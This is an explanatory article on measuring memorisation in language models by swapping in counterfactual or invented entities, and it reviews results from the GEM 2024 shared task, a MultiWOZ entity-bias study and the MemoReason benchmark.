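Researchers can create facts that a model can't have stored by changing the names and values in existing test items, without waiting for new events such as next weekend's matches. The task and the relations stay the same, so they can give a model both versions of each item and compare the scores in pairs.

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, give (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961) as an example of a factual input. A counterfactual input swaps in another real entity of the same type, such as (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961), which makes the fact false. A fictional input uses invented entities and values, such as (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397). A model that puts its input into words should do equally well on all three. A model that relies on recall may write that Lady Gaga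 was born in 1986, and it has nothing to recall about Wonyer Lator.

### New names in a dialogue test

MultiWOZ is a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services, mostly in Cambridge. A model reads each conversation and records what the user wants, such as the destination of a train. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train conversations, although there are 13 possible destinations. In one case, a model recorded Cambridge as the destination when nobody had mentioned it. The ordinary test set hides this bias because Cambridge is just as common there, so the guess is often right.

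Qian and colleagues therefore made a new test set by replacing the entities with ones from another dialogue dataset, none of which occur in the training data. The accuracy of a fine-tuned BART model fell from 56% to 27%. In one altered conversation, the system offers the user a room at the Hotel Kings Cross, but the model recorded "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in it.

The 29-point fall overstates how often the model got an individual name wrong, because a turn counts as correct only if every item in the record is right. If each record had five items and the errors were independent, a fall in per-item accuracy from 89% to 77% would produce it. Some of the errors may also come from failing to copy unfamiliar names, as happened with the copying model that Shimorina and Gardent tested on restaurants. Qian and colleagues show examples of names that seem to come from memory,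 but don't count them.

### Three versions of the same facts

Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, brought the method to data-to-text generation. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of facts and asked it to turn them into text, without training it on the task or showing it any examples. It scored 42.4 BLEU on the 2020 WebNLG test set, while the best system in that year's challenge scored 53.9. It came much closer on METEOR, a metric that also gives credit for different forms of the same word. However, the model might have seen the test set before.

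Axelsson and Skantze collected new sets of connected facts about people from Wikidata, using 184 relations that often occur with people. They then made a counterfactual and a fictional copy of each set, with the same structure but different entities. They used GPT-3 to invent entities of each type for the fictional copies. They found a significant connection between the tested model's prior knowledge of the facts and the quality of its text.

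That result comes from a single model. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test of the same design, in which research teams ran their own systems on common test data. There were six parallel test sets: factual, counterfactual and fictional versions of inputs from WebNLG, and the same three versions of new inputs from Wikidata.

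For the human evaluation, the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each set, 30 for each input size from two to seven facts. At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including whether it contained only information from the input. The organisers told them not to consider whether the facts were true. The table gives the average ratings on this criterion for the six English systems that were run on all the test sets.

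| System | How it works | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompts language models with similar WebNLG examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a few facts at a time | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Hand-written rules | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
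| DCU-NLG-Small | Hand-written rules, then a small T5 to improve the wording | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

RDFpyrealb works as a control because it is rule-based and stores no facts about real entities such as Lady Gaga. Its ratings hardly changed, so the raters don't seem to have marked texts down just for being strange. The other systems each lost between 0.28 and 0.57 points on counterfactual inputs. DCU-NLG-Small also starts from hand-written rules but lost the most, probably because a T5 model rewrites its sentences. OSU CompLing's training data included counterfactual and fictional inputs, but its ratings still fell on both.

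The organisers call the overall loss moderate, and it is not much larger than changes that memorisation can't explain. For example, RDFpyrealb's grammar rating rose from 4.32 on factual inputs to 4.62 on fictional ones. The significance tests compare different systems on one version of the data, not the same system across versions. The comparison between versions is strictly paired only if the three samples contain the same underlying inputs, but the organisers describe sampling only by input size.

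Automatic scores were less useful. On the Wikidata inputs, DipInfo-UniTo's BLEU score rose from 27.2 on factual inputs to 32.0 on counterfactual ones, while its human rating for avoiding unsupported content fell from 6.05 to 5.71. People had written a new reference text for each version of each input, and the organisers suspect a problem with some of these references. Anyone who builds paired inputs therefore also needs comparable references, which they could create by making the same replacements in one original text.

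The shared task also tested new relations, since none of Wikidata's 74 relations were in WebNLG under the same name (17 had a direct equivalent). Sedoc and colleagues conclude that only the systems using rules did worse on these out-of-domain inputs. RDFpyrealb's average rating for avoiding unsupported content fell from 5.47 to 5.00, and DCU-NLG-Small's fell from 4.50 to 4.12. The ratings of two of the language-model systems also fell by about 0.15, but those of SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo rose.

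The organisers suggest that the language models had already been trained on the Wikipedia texts behind the Wikidata facts. If so, these inputs were new for the rules but only partly new for the language models. RDFpyrealb had trouble with new relations but not with new entities, while the language models mostly had trouble with new entities instead. A benchmark that changed only the relations or only the entities would have favoured one kind of system.

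### Invented documents with the same logic

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the method to questions about longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each. Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, and others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. They made ten fictional variants of each introduction, which gives 12,000 fictional questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

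Random replacements would break many of these documents. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers have to add up too. The researchers therefore wrote rules for each document:

- Totals still equal the sum of their parts.
- Dates and numbers stay in the same order, so nobody dies before being born.
- New values stay close to the originals, so nobody lives to 800.
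- Linked names match, such as a country and the word for its people.

A solver chose numbers that satisfied the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed pronounceable names, and the researchers checked that they didn't already exist. Claude also drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people reviewed them over about 200 hours. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed correction, so automating the whole process would be risky.

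The table gives the accuracy of nine models on all the questions and the change in percentage points on reasoning questions when the document became fictional. The researchers separated questions whose answers change with the replacements from those whose answers stay the same.

| Model | Factual | Fictional | Change, answer changes | Change, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −1.7 |
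| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions. When the answers stayed the same, only three did significantly worse. If strange names simply made the documents harder to read, we might expect similar losses in both groups, though the questions in the two groups also differ.

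Models seem to have rarely ignored the altered document and given the real answer from memory, although that would be the obvious explanation. Tighidet and colleagues report a "shortcut rate" of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions, which is meant to show how often a wrong answer matched the real one.

These rates probably understate the share of wrong answers that came from memory. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers averaged the rate over all questions and counted a question with no wrong answers as zero. The main figures appear to use the same method. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 41 wrong answers on questions that only required finding a fact, and its rate was 1.0%, but 1.0% of 41 is less than one answer. Its rate of 2.0% on 300 reasoning questions, each with ten variants, could therefore represent from 6 to 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 2% to 19%. Even at 19%, most of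 its wrong answers were not the remembered one.

But memory can raise a model's factual score even if the model never gives remembered answers to the fictional questions. Suppose a model subtracts two dates wrongly but has memorised how long the Apollo programme lasted, so it gets the factual question right. In the fictional version it makes the same mistake, has no memorised answer to correct it, and gives an answer that matches neither document. The low shortcut rate is therefore good evidence that models rarely override a document with a remembered answer, but weak evidence that memory contributes little to their factual scores.

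More reasoning didn't remove the gap between factual and fictional accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. At low, medium and high effort, its factual accuracy was 90.8%, 94.3% and 92.7%, and the gap was 3.1, 4.4 and 4.4 points. The differences between these gaps aren't significant. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons step by step, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 points on fictional ones, so reasoning helped slightly more with the familiar documents.

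### Conflict with stored knowledge

A model may score lower on altered inputs even if it wasn't reciting memorised answers to the original ones. Swapped facts contradict what the model has stored, and the contradiction may itself cause errors. The model might hedge, try to reconcile the two versions, or lose track of which entity has which property.

Comparing counterfactual with fictional inputs helps to measure how much conflict with memorised facts harms a model's output, because nothing the model has memorised contradicts a claim about an invented person. In the GEM results, SaarLST recovered most of its loss on counterfactual inputs when the entities were invented. On the WebNLG inputs, its rating was slightly higher for fictional facts (5.76) than for real ones (5.61), and lowest for counterfactual ones (5.14). For this system, the problem seems to have been conflict rather than unfamiliar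 names. But DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worse on fictional inputs than on counterfactual ones, so conflict can't be the whole explanation for them.

Tighidet and colleagues tested the effect of conflict on seven models by replacing only 10% to 90% of the entities, so that real names stood next to invented facts. Accuracy was usually lowest with 50–80% replaced, then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.9% with 80% replaced and rose to 92.3% with all of them replaced. Six of the models recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points. We would expect some recovery if conflict caused errors, but these gains are small, and the researchers don't claim they are statistically significant.

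Conflict can also remain after every name has changed. If a document calls an invented runner the greatest sprinter in history, a model may still connect the description with Usain Bolt. The MemoReason annotators looked for descriptions that pointed to one real person or thing and made them vaguer where they could.

A reviewer should also read the wrong outputs. If a model writes "1986" for Lady Gaga, it has replaced the input with a stored fact, which is the fault the test is meant to detect, whereas "1916" would be some other mistake.

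### Unusual names

An invented name such as "Wonyer Lator" may be split into more tokens, and rarer ones, than a famous name. This gives even a model that never relied on memory more chances to misspell the name or lose track of it.

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) tests models by replacing entity names with names from several sources, including the same test set, common names and arbitrary strings. Models did worse on the renamed versions of all five datasets. If a model does badly only with arbitrary strings, the form of the names is a likely cause. If it also does badly with ordinary names, the loss probably has more to do with what the model associates with the original entity. The paper also found that SpanBERT was more robust to renaming than RoBERTa, although the two had similar accuracy on the original questions.

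Builders can reduce the problem by making new people out of common first names and surnames, and by matching the number of tokens in the old and new names. They can also replace only the names and ask questions whose answers don't change. Tighidet and colleagues did this with three models on 400 questions:

| Model | Names replaced | Numbers and dates replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −3.8 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
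| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | −1.7 | −4.5 | −4.0 |

New names alone significantly lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's accuracy, while new numbers and dates did the same for Qwen3.5. Replacing any other single kind of entity didn't change accuracy significantly. A dataset builder who replaced only names would therefore have found no significant drop in Qwen3.5's accuracy.

If the loss comes from memory, it should be larger for documents about entities that appear often in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues could check this for OLMo 3 7B Think because its training data are public. They found no clear relationship between how often a document's names occurred in the training data and how much accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.10). This counts somewhat against a simple memory explanation. But they had chosen well-known subjects, so the names may not have varied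 enough in frequency to reveal a relationship.

### Implausible values

Invented values can look like mistakes. A model given a birth year of 4397 may leave it out or change it to something more likely, and a careful human writer might do the same. The GEM fictional sets contain such values, so some of the drop in performance on them could come from a reasonable reaction to values that look wrong.

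MemoReason limits the new values and sets rules for totals and dates to avoid absurd values. The losses remained, so such values can't explain them. Replacing only the numbers and dates, as in the table above, shows how much the remaining unfamiliar values matter.

Human performance on the altered items would be a useful check on all these explanations. The GEM organisers collected human-written texts for all six test sets, but the raters scored human texts only for the factual WebNLG inputs, so the published ratings can't provide that check.

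The football league could make both kinds of test from its own database. For the fictional version, it would combine common first names and surnames into full names that no known player has, keep ages and goal totals within the normal range, and make sure each player's goals by season add up to the career total. For the counterfactual version, it would swap the records of real players in the same position. If the program did well on the invented players but kept giving the real players their old clubs, the league would know not to trust it after a transfer.
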